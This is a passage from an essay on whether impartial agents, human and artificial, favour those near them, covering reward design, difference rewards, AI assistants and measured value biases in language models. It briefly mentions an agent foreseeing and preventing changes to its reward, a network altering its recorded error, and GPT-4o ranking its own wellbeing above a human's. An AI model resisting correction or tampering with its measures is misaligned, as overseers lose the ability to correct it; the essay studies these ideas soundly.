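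These birds plan to collect as much internal reward as possible, so it is fair to call that reward their goal. It differs from the designer's goal, and the designer does better because of the difference. But the experiments only show that a limited agent does better with *some* other goal. They don't show that this goal should be partial, because rewarding novelty doesn't favour anyone, and the experiments include no one whose welfare a bird could favour.

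Finding a good internal reward also takes computation, which the agent could have used to plan further ahead. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a method for improving the reward while the agent acts. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) then compared agents that spent all their computing time for each decision on planning with agents that had the same amount of time but spent part of it adjusting their own internal reward.

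In a small foraging task, adjusting the reward worked better than planning alone when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, and worse when it had more. In the board game Othello, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per move at one setting, but the agents that did so still played better than ordinary planners given the same time. In a simulated taxi task, agents that learned to choose a different internal reward for each situation did much better than ordinary planners when they started with an accurate model of the task and had less than about 4 milliseconds per decision. They did badly when they also had to learn the model.

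The agents that adjusted their own rewards had two parts, an actor that pursued the internal reward and a critic that chose this reward by how well it served the designer's goal. Juan's motives are organised in much the same way. His love for Linda guides his daily actions, while his impartial commitment can lead him to change how he lives.

### Learning from a total

A designer that cares about everyone equally might still reward each of its agents for helping only a few people. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who each treat one patient a day. Patients' results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10. Each doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is better by 4 on average.

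Suppose the hospital tells a doctor only the total result for all 100 patients. That total has a standard deviation of 100, because it includes chance variation in the other 99 patients' results as well as her own patient's. She would have to try each treatment on 5,000 days, or about 27 years in all, for the difference of 4 to be twice its standard error. If she learns her own patient's result instead, she needs only 50 days for each treatment.

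Researchers who train groups of artificial agents have the same problem, and one solution is a *difference reward*:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z is what all the agents do, G(z) is the total value that results, and G(z₋ᵢ) is what the total would have been if agent i had done nothing or some fixed default act. Agent i can't affect the second term, so anything it does that raises its reward by 5 also raises the total by 5. Subtracting that term also removes most of the variation in the reward that comes from other agents.

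David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues tested this idea around 2000 on a problem in which many simulated agents each choose a night of the week to go to a bar. A night at the bar is most valuable when the bar is neither empty nor overcrowded. Agents that learned from difference rewards achieved better attendance overall than agents that learned from the shared total.

A difference reward can look like a partial goal because, on an ordinary day, a doctor's difference reward equals the benefit to the patient she treats. Comparing four rewards on two unusual days shows how it differs from caring only about the patients on her own list. On the first day, she can treat either her own patient, who would gain 6, or a colleague's patient, who would gain 14 and whom nobody else can treat. On the second, a colleague is already giving her patient everything he needs, which is worth 6 to him.

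| Reward | Days needed to test each treatment | Patient she treats when a colleague's would gain more | Her reward for repeating a colleague's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for all patients | 5,000 | Colleague's | Nothing extra |
| Difference she makes | 50 | Colleague's | 0 |
| Results of patients on her list | 50 | Her own | Nothing extra |
| Results of every patient she personally treats | 50 | Colleague's | 6 |

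Only the reward for results on her own list gives her a partial final goal. The difference reward counts whatever good she does for anyone, and in Regan's example it would stop Jones from joining a group that doesn't need him. But it doesn't solve every coordination problem. If the default act is to leave the button alone and both Whiff and Poof do so, each gets a difference reward of zero. Either would get −6 by pushing alone, so neither has a reason to change.

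The hospital might still prefer to reward doctors for results on their own lists, because this is much easier. To calculate the difference a doctor makes, it has to estimate what would have happened without her, including whether her patient would have recovered anyway. If a colleague's patient would gain 8 more than her own on one day in 20, a doctor who always stays with her own list loses 0.4 a day on average. A doctor who hasn't yet learned which treatment is better, and chooses at random, loses 2 a day. For many years, rewarding doctors for their lists is therefore better than rewarding them for the total.

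However, this argument assumes that the doctor can learn only from her reward. A real doctor could care about all 100 patients and still look at her own patient's file to see which treatment works. She would learn just as quickly, and would leave her list when a colleague's patient needed her more. Samuelson and Swinkels mention Arthur Robson's similar suggestion that people who cared only about having descendants would have too few of them to learn from. This too gives agents a reason to *value* intermediate results only if they can't learn from those results without valuing them.

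### Optimising only some effects

Training can narrow an agent's concerns even when its designer doesn't intend this. In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski uses the term "partial agency" for systems that optimise some of their effects and ignore others. A system that predicts the weather, for instance, should improve its accuracy by adjusting its predictions, not by influencing the weather. Another example is a myopic agent, which tries to do well in the current round of a game even if this makes later rounds worse.

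He thinks ordinary training tends to produce such systems. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly worse, adding a loss of 0.1, in a way that made the next question easier and saved a loss of 1. If training adjusts the network after each question, it penalises the parts that caused the first loss. The saving on the second question reinforces whichever parts produced the second answer, which may not be the parts that made the question easier. Training therefore tends to remove this behaviour, even though it lowers the total loss.

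Demski's explanation is that learning is basically episodic. A system improves by doing roughly the same thing many times and getting feedback each time, so it learns to care about what happens before the feedback arrives. Reinforcement learning tracks effects across time but usually gives less weight to later rewards, which also limits how far ahead the system looks. Demski calls his intuitions "very rough" and doesn't claim that all learning produces partial agents. A system could respond myopically during training while having values that extend further. In the comments, a reader pointed out that a network trained to reduce its errors might come to care about the recorded error itself and so try to alter the record.

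Partial agency in Demski's sense is different from favouritism. A system that maximises the total welfare of everyone in a city by midnight is a partial agent, because it ignores the effects its actions will have tomorrow, but it counts everyone in the city equally. A mother who spends decades using every means she has to advance her son's career shows favouritism but little partial agency, because she ignores few of the effects that matter to him.

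But partial agency can cause partial conduct. If help for people nearby works before midnight, while help for people further away takes a week, the system will help only those nearby. It would do the reverse if the timings were swapped. Learning more about next week wouldn't change what it does, because its goal excludes effects after midnight.

### When the limits loosen

Suppose a new records system lets our doctor on the night ward see, without any effort, that treating a colleague's patient would be worth 14 and treating her own only 6. If she kept to her own list only as a procedure, she will treat the colleague's patient. But if she has come to give her own patients three times as much weight, she will value treating her own patient at 18 and stay with him.

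How she got this goal affects whether she can lose it. If she adopted it herself for impartial reasons, it had to bring a benefit that following a rule couldn't, such as her patients' trust in her devotion to them. If she also kept an impartial commitment like Juan's, she now has a reason to care less about her own list, unless her patients' trust still outweighs the good lost through her loyalty. If she gave up that commitment, her values give her no reason to change.

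Natural selection could only have produced the doctor's goal if there were mistakes that a taste could correct more easily than better beliefs could, and if those mistakes favoured the people she favours. The taste remains after the mistakes are gone. Rayo and Becker point out that our environment now changes much faster than evolution can adapt us to it, so we still have many tastes that suited hunter-gatherers. Better records would help the doctor make better choices given what she cares about, but she would still care more about some people than others.

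The hospital would benefit from giving the doctor a different goal only if she couldn't serve the hospital's own goal well and it could find a better one for her without spending too much. The worm experiments suggest that this benefit disappears once an agent can plan far enough ahead. But a bird whose reward was chosen for planning three moves ahead won't start valuing only worms when it can plan eight moves ahead. It will use the extra foresight to look for novelty, and its designer will have to change the reward. If Omohundro is right about goals, changing the reward could become harder as agents improve, because an agent that can plan further ahead is also more likely to foresee the change and try to prevent it.

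## How far do the arguments apply to artificial agents?

The arguments so far don't depend on the agent being human. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a set of capacities, such as representing a situation, pursuing goals and learning from results, which a system can have to different degrees. It notes that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems and leave the systems to work out the steps. So a company could tell an agent built on a large language model, a system that learns to predict text, to count everyone's good equally. The agent's information and deliberation would still be limited, but its limits would differ from ours, and some of the differences weaken the case for a local focus.

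### Evidence from one side

A chatbot sees what its user types and any files the user shares, and it usually learns about the user's boss, ex-husband or neighbour only from the user. It can therefore tailor its help to the user much better than to anyone else involved, which gives it the same reason to concentrate on the user that a doctor has to concentrate on her own patients. But the person it knows best changes with every conversation, whereas someone who favours her friends may favour the same few people for decades. A chatbot that favours its users will favour each of them in turn, but never the people who don't use it.

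A chatbot's evidence about third parties is often biased as well as limited. Suppose a user wants help with a complaint against a colleague, and half of such complaints are fair. Helping with a fair complaint does 20 units of net good across everyone affected, and helping with an unfair one does 20 units of net harm. The user's story sounds convincing in 90% of fair cases and 60% of unfair ones. After a convincing story, the chatbot's credence that the complaint is fair should be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The expected value of helping is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, but a chatbot that simply believed its user would estimate it at 20. A chatbot that knows mostly about its user therefore has a stronger case for focusing on the user when nobody else is affected, but has reason to be cautious when somebody else could be harmed.

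Language models also have some information about people almost everywhere, which few humans have. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how well nine open models could reproduce the value judgements of people in 59 countries. The models' average accuracy ranged from 54% to 74%. The accuracy of the best one, GLM-4-9B, still varied between countries, with a spread of about 5% of its average. An agent with this information has less reason than a villager to keep its help within one country, though it has very little information about any particular person in those countries.

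### When asking is nearly free

An artificial agent can read in seconds a file that would take a person an hour. Suppose each inquiry therefore takes a hundredth of the effort it took in the earlier search examples. An agent looking for one person to help would then consider about 305 people instead of 5 or 6.

People who are easy to ask about also lose most of their advantage when inquiry takes little effort. When asking about a stranger took three times as much effort as asking about one of ten neighbours, the agent asked about strangers only 6% of the time. If we divide the effort of both kinds of inquiry by 100, the agent stops searching only when it finds a neighbour who would gain at least 45.9, instead of 26.7. Fewer than one person in 200 would gain that much, so the agent goes on to ask about strangers 95% of the time.

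This difference between human and artificial agents probably weakens the case for local focus more than any other. However, it only helps if the information exists in a form the agent can read. If somebody has to visit a family to find out what they need, the agent must wait for the visit like anyone else. The company that pays for the computing may also allow only enough for the user's own task.

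### Memory and copies

A chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations can't build commitments that are hard to replace, like the weekly lifts to the hospital, so the case for local focus is weaker. Storing facts about each user strengthens the case again, especially if the developer keeps users' information separate to protect their privacy. The chatbot can then use what it has learned from Ann only to help Ann, even if Ben has the same illness.

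Companies can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the copies can exchange messages, they can draw up a shared list of who needs help and divide it among themselves, so they don't need a rule like "help whoever is nearest" to avoid duplicating each other's work. If they can't, assigning each copy to its own user also prevents duplication.

Copies of a model also share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people misjudge how much strangers gain from help, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of their average error is only about 0.3, because most of the errors cancel out. If 1,000 copies of one model all make the same error, the standard deviation of their average error is still 10, because nothing cancels out. Every copy of a model that underestimates what strangers gain would therefore neglect them.

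But copies should be able to predict each other easily. If Whiff and Poof, the agents with the two buttons, run the same program on the same input, each can be nearly certain that the other will do the same. Each can then expect a value of about 10 from pushing and about 6 from not pushing. Some philosophers would object that Whiff's push doesn't *cause* Poof's, so Whiff shouldn't count the correlation as a reason to push. But anyone writing the program for both agents should make it push.

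Copies of an agent are less able to predict each other when they work for different people. If one copy is negotiating rent for a landlord and another for the tenant, neither can predict the other's offer without knowing its instructions. But when copies can rely on each other, they can take on large tasks that an isolated agent would have to leave alone, which weakens the case for local focus.

### One choice or a policy?

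Whoever designs an artificial agent that runs in many copies has to decide whether to consider the copies' choices one at a time or all together. The underlying question is which people the agent acts for, and this is often unclear. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A self-driving car could act for its owner, who would otherwise have made each choice while driving, or for the manufacturer or regulator, who can decide how every car of that type behaves.

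In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first even after reflection, and that choosing it would be neither irrational nor immoral.

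Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, and their outcomes are independent. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. The second policy does worse only if it succeeds fewer than 34 times, which has a probability of about 0.04% (Thoma says only that it is below 0.5%). Thoma concludes that the designer should make the centre choose the second accident every time.

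How convincing this is depends on the probabilities and the number of choices. Thoma also mentions a version in which the team has a 34% chance of saving three people, so the risky option saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 choices, the risky policy would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. The designer would need to be settling roughly 27,000 choices for that chance to fall to 1%.

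An agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved would choose the second accident under either framing. But many people are more cautious than this, and strangers may lose out if assistants copy their users' caution. Suppose an assistant can spend an hour helping its user, who will certainly gain 20, or helping a third party, who is equally likely to gain 50 or nothing. A cautious user would want the certain 20, even if they count everyone's good equally. A company settling 100 such choices together would probably have its assistants help the third parties, who would gain 2,500 on average, with only about a 2% chance of gaining less than the 2,000 that users would certainly gain. Ignorance about strangers therefore gives a cautious agent a reason to favour the user when it considers the choices one at a time, but this reason largely disappears when it considers them together as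 a policy.

This assumes that the third parties' outcomes are independent. If they all gain 50 or nothing depending on a single fact, such as whether a new kind of advice works, the policy has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Copies that learned from the same data may often be in this position. A cautious company would then have the same reason to hesitate as a cautious user.

The framing can also matter to an agent with no special caution, if the choices affect one another. Thoma sets these cases aside because the individual users might agree to a coordinated solution. But suppose all 100 graduates in Hayward's dilemma, whose reform needs 70 campaigners, ask the same chatbot what to do. If it considers them one at a time and treats the others' choices as coin tosses, it will advise them all to give to charity, for a total of 500. If it considers them together, it can randomise its advice,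 giving each graduate an 80% chance of being told to campaign. At least 70 would then almost certainly get that advice, and if everyone follows the advice they get, the average total is about 1,094. The copies of the chatbot can do this without exchanging messages.

Thoma thinks either answer to the moral proxy problem has serious drawbacks. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and governments and companies can stay neutral by leaving such decisions to individuals. Users may also feel responsible for what their machines do. But designers are settling many choices at once, and if they ignore this, the overall results will almost certainly be worse. Considering the choices together seems right for an agent with an impartial value function, because it takes account of everyone the copies affect. However, such a function doesn't determine who has the authority to make the choice,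 which is largely what Thoma's worry about neutrality concerns.

### An artificial impartial spectator

Adam Smith thought that people could judge their own conduct by asking how an impartial spectator would see it. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggests that a machine could help fill this role. We build our inner spectator from the attitudes of our society and our memories of one life. A model could learn from a much wider range of circumstances, and it might be free of the self-interest that distorts our own judgement.

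Tomczak himself warns that a model that has learned only from our society may repeat our biases and make them worse. Smith's spectator also needs sympathy, and nobody has mechanised the emotions involved. Even if the model could explain its verdicts, we might be unable to tell whether they were better justified than ours. He therefore sees the model as a source of second opinions for people who suspect that their own judgement is at fault, and leaves them responsible for deciding.

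Another difficulty is that a chatbot's evidence is one-sided. If two neighbours quarrel and each describes it separately to the same model, the model could be perfectly impartial and still tell each that they are right. To act as Smith's spectator, it would have to hear from both neighbours.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka doubts that AI can be objective in the way its supporters hope. People choose the data, the labels and the kinds of error that a system should avoid. A bank may want its model to avoid risky loans rather than judge every applicant accurately, and the model may then reject many people who would have repaid. Susienka also discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. It was more likely to wrongly rate Black people as dangerous and white people as safe.

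Susienka's main objection would apply even if AI made every decision correctly and without bias. She argues that people who are sent to prison for life or refused life-saving treatment deserve to have that decision made by a person who appreciates what it means for them. This is a serious objection to letting machines decide, but it doesn't show that they would weigh people unequally. A judge who consulted an artificial spectator and then decided for herself might avoid the objection. But Susienka warns that people tend to follow such recommendations even when they know the system's limitations.

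### How models trade off lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models value. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

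P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the model is equally likely to choose either outcome if both have the same average utility. This approach worked better for larger models, whose answers were more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

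To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people N from each country X and fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

*Utility Engineering* estimated that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

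Because the curves are logarithmic, a weak preference for one country can produce a high exchange rate. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the vertical distance between the curves. With a slope of 1, the curves must be 2.3 apart to give a rate of ten to one, but with a slope of 0.2 they need only be 0.46 apart. A high rate could therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one country, or that it barely prefers saving ten people to saving one. The model fails the swap test in both cases, but in the second its main fault is giving too little weight to numbers.

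The ranking also doesn't seem to reflect a local focus. GPT-4o comes from an American company and must have been trained on a great deal of American writing. If it favoured the people its training data covered most, we would expect American lives to rank near the top, but they don't.

More recent work casts doubt on whether one set of numbers can describe a model's values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes in five contexts: a bare question, and the same question as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order barely changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The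 rate at which a model traded money for a life varied by a factor of about 1.9.

The ratios that Trhlik and colleagues report show that researchers who measure a model's values in one context can't assume that it will have the same values in another. They don't show that the ten-to-one figure would disappear if GPT-4o were writing a school essay, because they differ somewhat from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates. Trhlik and colleagues divide the utility of one outcome by that of another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculate how many lives in one country balance a given number in another.

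In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on subjective questions, such as which has better "vibes". The French, Chinese and Claude models all leaned towards countries in the Global South. All five models leaned further towards the Global South when writing a video script, and further towards the Global North when answering the question on its own.

A model's answers may also have little to do with what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes this "utility-behavior gap" in language models. In its tests, the small model Qwen3.5 9B gave its highest country scores to saving 60 people in Bangladesh, Yemen or Sudan, and some of its lowest to saving one person in Saudi Arabia or Russia. If scores like these don't influence a model's behaviour, they are poor evidence that it would favour anyone in practice.

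Unequal amounts of compensation also do not always reflect unequal concern. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models proposed different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries, and it takes no position on whether they should. Suppose the delay costs one person £20 in lost wages and another £4. Equal treatment could mean paying each person what they lost or paying both the same amount. An agent maximising total welfare might pay the poorer person more, because each pound would benefit them more.

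### A taste for machine-written text

Language models may also favour people because of how they write, or because of who wrote for them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five language models wrote their own versions. Each of the five then chose between products, papers or films on the basis of one human text and one machine text about the same item. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 wrote the machine version, the models and the assistants chose it this often:

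| Type of text | Language models | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with humans matters because the machine-written texts might have been better. The differences were smaller when an older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the texts, and for films there was almost no difference (56% and 57%). Critics also questioned the human texts. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that these were real product listings and abstracts, which experts usually write. The human baseline is the weaker part of the study. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen assistants are too few to show much about what people in general prefer.

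The results could mean that each model favours itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing the data. He estimated how attractive each model's writing was to all five models, and how much each model liked machine-written text in general. He then checked whether models chose their own writing more often than these two factors predict. They did so by an average of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis would have detected a difference of 5 points 97% of the time, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3.

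So the models seem to prefer machine-written text in general, without favouring their own. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. This preference would still lead an agent to treat people unequally. If two sellers offer the same product and only one can afford a good language model, that seller has an advantage. Laurito and colleagues call what the other seller would have to pay to catch up a "gate tax". Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, study the same problem in job applications, where a model's preference for certain prose could decide who gets an interview.

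### Telling bias from limits

Language models learn some of their favouritism from human writing. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, favoured the in-group and disparaged outsiders, much as humans do. So did some of the models with further training. A model can pick up this habit by imitation, even if its limited information and deliberation give it no reason to favour anyone.

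If partiality comes from an agent's limits, it should change when the limits change. To test this, an experimenter could tell a model to maximise the total benefit and count everyone equally, then ask it to help one of two people with either meals or lifts. The experimenter would keep the instructions the same while varying how much evidence the model has about each person and how much computing it can use, and swapping the two people's names and nationalities.

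The earlier tailoring formula lets us compare the model with an ideal agent. If the model's notes explain 81% of the variance in one person's needs and 9% in the other's, an ideal agent will favour the better-known person unless the other's average gain is at least 2.4 higher. If the model switches only when that gain is 6 higher, the difference in knowledge explains 2.4 of this, and something else must explain the remaining 3.6. The model is probably biased if it still favours the same person by 3.6 when the notes are equally informative about both, and the preference follows the name when the experimenter swaps names.

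The effect of limited computation needs a separate test. If a model neglects the second person because reading another file takes too much computation, it should read both files when it is given more. The experimenter could record which files it opens, as the Czech researchers did with landlords and employers. A biased model might also read both files but still choose the same person.

Biases can affect a model's credences as well as its values. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that people from one country gain less from help. Full evidence about each person would correct this belief, so the favouritism would disappear, just as it would for an unbiased agent that had lacked information. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter would also have to test the model with only names and nationalities, and compare its choices with reliable statistics on how much each group gains.

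None of the experiments above does all of this. Trhlik and colleagues come closest, since they changed the task while keeping the outcomes fixed. They also tested the models both with up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and with no reasoning before the answer. The same broad patterns appeared both times, which is some evidence that they don't come from a lack of time to think. But the models had no instruction to be impartial and no information about particular people, so we can't tell from this experiment whether better evidence would have made them treat people more equally.

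### Serving the user by design

A developer can also deliberately make a model focus on its user. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude acts on behalf of Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and their users, but it should still care about other people. If it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It should take particular care not to cause harm itself, but be cautious about stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to deal with.

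OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. The assistant should help the user within these rules, some of which protect third parties from serious harm. Under versions from late 2025, the assistant should also not take on further goals of its own, such as enforcing the law or morality.

Both documents treat the user rather like a patient on a doctor's list, but they protect other people in different ways. Anthropic relies more on Claude's own concern for others, which might help it notice when focusing on the user is doing more harm than good. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, which are easier to check but protect third parties only in the situations they cover.

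Anthropic's constitution also uses something like Thoma's high-level framing. Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that is best overall. Suppose 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer is worth 1 unit to each of the 999 who want to stay safe, but one person would use it to do 100 units of harm. Answering then has a net value of 899 units. If that person would instead do 10,000 units of harm, Claude should refuse everyone, including the other 999. Each user therefore gets the response that is best across everyone who might be asking, which may not be the best one for that user.

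An impartial designer could defend a focus on users much as Goodin defends the doctors' lists. Users know what they want, and an assistant that kept leaving their tasks unfinished to look for someone in greater need would soon have no users. These are reasons for a partial procedure. But a model that learns from users' approval might come to value that approval for its own sake, just as the simulated bird came to value novelty. It would then have a partial final goal that its designer did not intend.

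Goodin's defence also requires everyone to have a competent protector. Suppose a landlord has an excellent assistant and the tenant can't afford one. The rules about third parties may stop the landlord's assistant from deceiving the tenant, but they don't require it to look for arguments in the tenant's favour. An impartial designer would want a backup, such as free assistants for people who can't afford them, or a rule that gives more weight to third parties who have nobody acting for them.

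## Which assumptions about information and thinking produce the result?

Whether an impartial agent favours those near it depends on what it knows, how easily it can learn more and how much people's needs differ. We can see how much each matters by changing them one at a time in a single example.

The neighbour and the stranger across town would each gain 20 on average from meals or lifts. The agent's evidence explains 81% of the variance in what suits the neighbour and 9% for the stranger, so helping the neighbour is worth about 23.6 and helping the stranger about 21.2.

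| What changes | Helping the neighbour | Helping the stranger | Does partial conduct towards the neighbour remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6 | 21.2 | Yes |
| The agent knows equally little about both | 21.2 | 21.2 | No, but a new favourite can emerge |
| The stranger's average gain is 12% higher | 23.59 | 23.60 | No |
| The agent gives money, and the stranger has a tenth of the neighbour's income | 24 | 240 | No |
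| An intermediary finds out what the stranger needs | 23.6 | 23.2, minus the fee | Yes, by a small margin |
| Thinking costs nothing, but the evidence is the same | 23.6 | 21.2 | Yes |
| Needs change quickly, and the agent has seen neither person lately | 21.8 | 20.6 | Yes, but it is weaker |
| Needs change quickly, and the agent sees only the neighbour every day | 23.6 | 20.6 | Yes, and it is stronger |

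### Equal ignorance

The agent has no reason to prefer the neighbour if its evidence explains the same share of the variance for each person, whether that share is 9% or 81%. The neighbour's advantage comes entirely from the difference in how much the agent knows about each of them.

A tie may not last, though. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, helps the stranger, and learns enough while doing so that its evidence now explains 25% of the variance in what suits him. Helping him again is worth 22.0, compared with 21.2 for helping the neighbour, so the agent now favours the stranger as a result of the coin toss.

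Equal ignorance also leaves the ten helpers' reason for going next door, which was to avoid duplicating one another's work.

### Greater need

The neighbour's advantage of 2.4 is about 12% of the average gain. If the stranger's average gain is 22.4 instead of 20, the agent should help the stranger, by a narrow margin.

Differences in income are often much larger than that. Economists often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, u = ln(y), so an extra unit of money is worth 1/y. If the neighbour earns £50,000 a year and the stranger £5,000, an extra pound is worth ten times as much to the stranger. The ratio is a little lower for large gifts. An extra £1,000 raises ln(y) by 0.182 for the stranger and 0.0198 for the neighbour, a ratio of about nine.

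The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. If welfare rose with the square root of income instead, an extra pound would still be worth about three times as much to the stranger.

Meals or lifts might be worth 20 on average to the neighbour and 200 to the stranger. Better knowledge of the neighbour could make up for this tenfold difference only if people differed in which one suited them about 75 times as much as they do in the example. The wrong form of help would then usually do serious harm.

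### Buying information

Now suppose the agent can pay an intermediary to find out what the stranger needs, which raises the share of variance explained from 0.09 to 0.64. By the tailoring formula, this adds

0.4 × 10 × (√0.64 − √0.09) = 2.0

and helping the stranger becomes worth about 23.2. So the agent should never pay a fee that reduces the value of its help by more than 2.

The agent should often pay less. If the intermediary finds out the stranger's needs only after the agent has chosen whom to help, as a charity's staff might when they arrive, the agent should still choose the neighbour at 23.6, so the service is worth nothing to it. If the stranger's average gain were 1 higher, the service would be worth 0.6, and it would be worth the full 2 only if his average gain were at least 2.4 higher. If the agent could read the intermediary's report before choosing, the report would be worth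 about 1 even with equal average gains, because the agent would sometimes learn that one form of help would do the stranger an unusual amount of good.

The fee matters less when many people share it. GiveWell does more than 70,000 hours of research a year, according to its *Our Top Charities*, and it directed $427 million to charities in 2025. That is roughly one hour of research for every $6,100. If an hour costs $100, the research costs less than 2% of the money directed. Someone giving $5,000 alone could buy only one hour of research with 2% of their gift.

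### Free thinking

Even if thinking took no time or effort, the agent would choose the neighbour, because it cannot work out by thought alone whether the stranger's fridge is empty.

Making thinking free has some effect when the agent has to decide whom to ask about. In the earlier search example, asking about each of ten neighbours subtracted 0.5 from the agent's total value, and asking about a stranger subtracted 1.5. Suppose thinking accounted for 0.5 of each loss, and travel for the other 1 in the stranger's case. If thinking becomes free, the agent considers all ten neighbours and then asks about strangers 13% of the time. This is up from 6%, but far below the 95% it reached when the whole loss from each inquiry fell to a hundredth of its size.

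### Changing needs

The neighbour who couldn't drive last month may now need someone to cook. Suppose what suits each person now has a correlation of 0.5 with what suited them when the agent last had news of them. The advantage the agent gets from its evidence then halves for both people, and the gap between them falls from 2.4 to 1.2.

But if the agent sees the neighbour every day, its knowledge of her stays up to date while its knowledge of the stranger becomes outdated, and the gap grows to about 3. When needs change quickly, the agent has more reason to help the people it sees most often now, and less reason to help old friends it has lost touch with.

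Quick changes also make bought information less valuable. If the intermediary's report is as out of date as the agent's other information about the stranger, it adds 1 instead of 2.

### Does help work best where the agent knows most?

In the example, the neighbour and the stranger gain the same amount on average. If average gains were roughly equal in the real world, people would usually do the most good where they knew the most, but evidence on global health suggests that the gains are very far from equal.

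GiveWell estimates the average cost of saving a life through each of its four top charities between 2022 and 2024. For comparison, NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) summarises a study in which Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer used records of 37.5 million adults to examine the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes.

| Programme | Estimated cost per life saved |
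|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements (Helen Keller Intl) | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria (Malaria Consortium) | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination (New Incentives) | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $5,500 |
| Medicaid expansion in the United States | $5,400,000 |

By these estimates, a dollar spent on nets saves about a thousand times as many lives as a dollar spent on expanding Medicaid. The comparison is unfair to Medicaid in several ways. Medicaid also improves health and protects people from medical bills, which the $5.4 million figure doesn't count. GiveWell looks for the best programmes it can find, while Medicaid is just a large one, and there may be cheaper ways to save lives in America. And when someone selects the programmes with the highest estimates, some will be selected because their estimates are too high.

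The gap is too large for these objections to close. Suppose Medicaid's other benefits are worth nine times as much as the lives it saves, and nets cost four times as much per life saved as GiveWell estimates. A dollar spent on nets would still do about 25 times as much good as a dollar spent on Medicaid.

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their price, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). If a child saved by a net gains 40 such years, each costs about $140, or a little over £100. Discounting later years might double that cost, but NICE's threshold would still be more than a hundred times higher. The threshold is roughly the most the health service will normally pay, so many of its treatments cost less than this per year gained.

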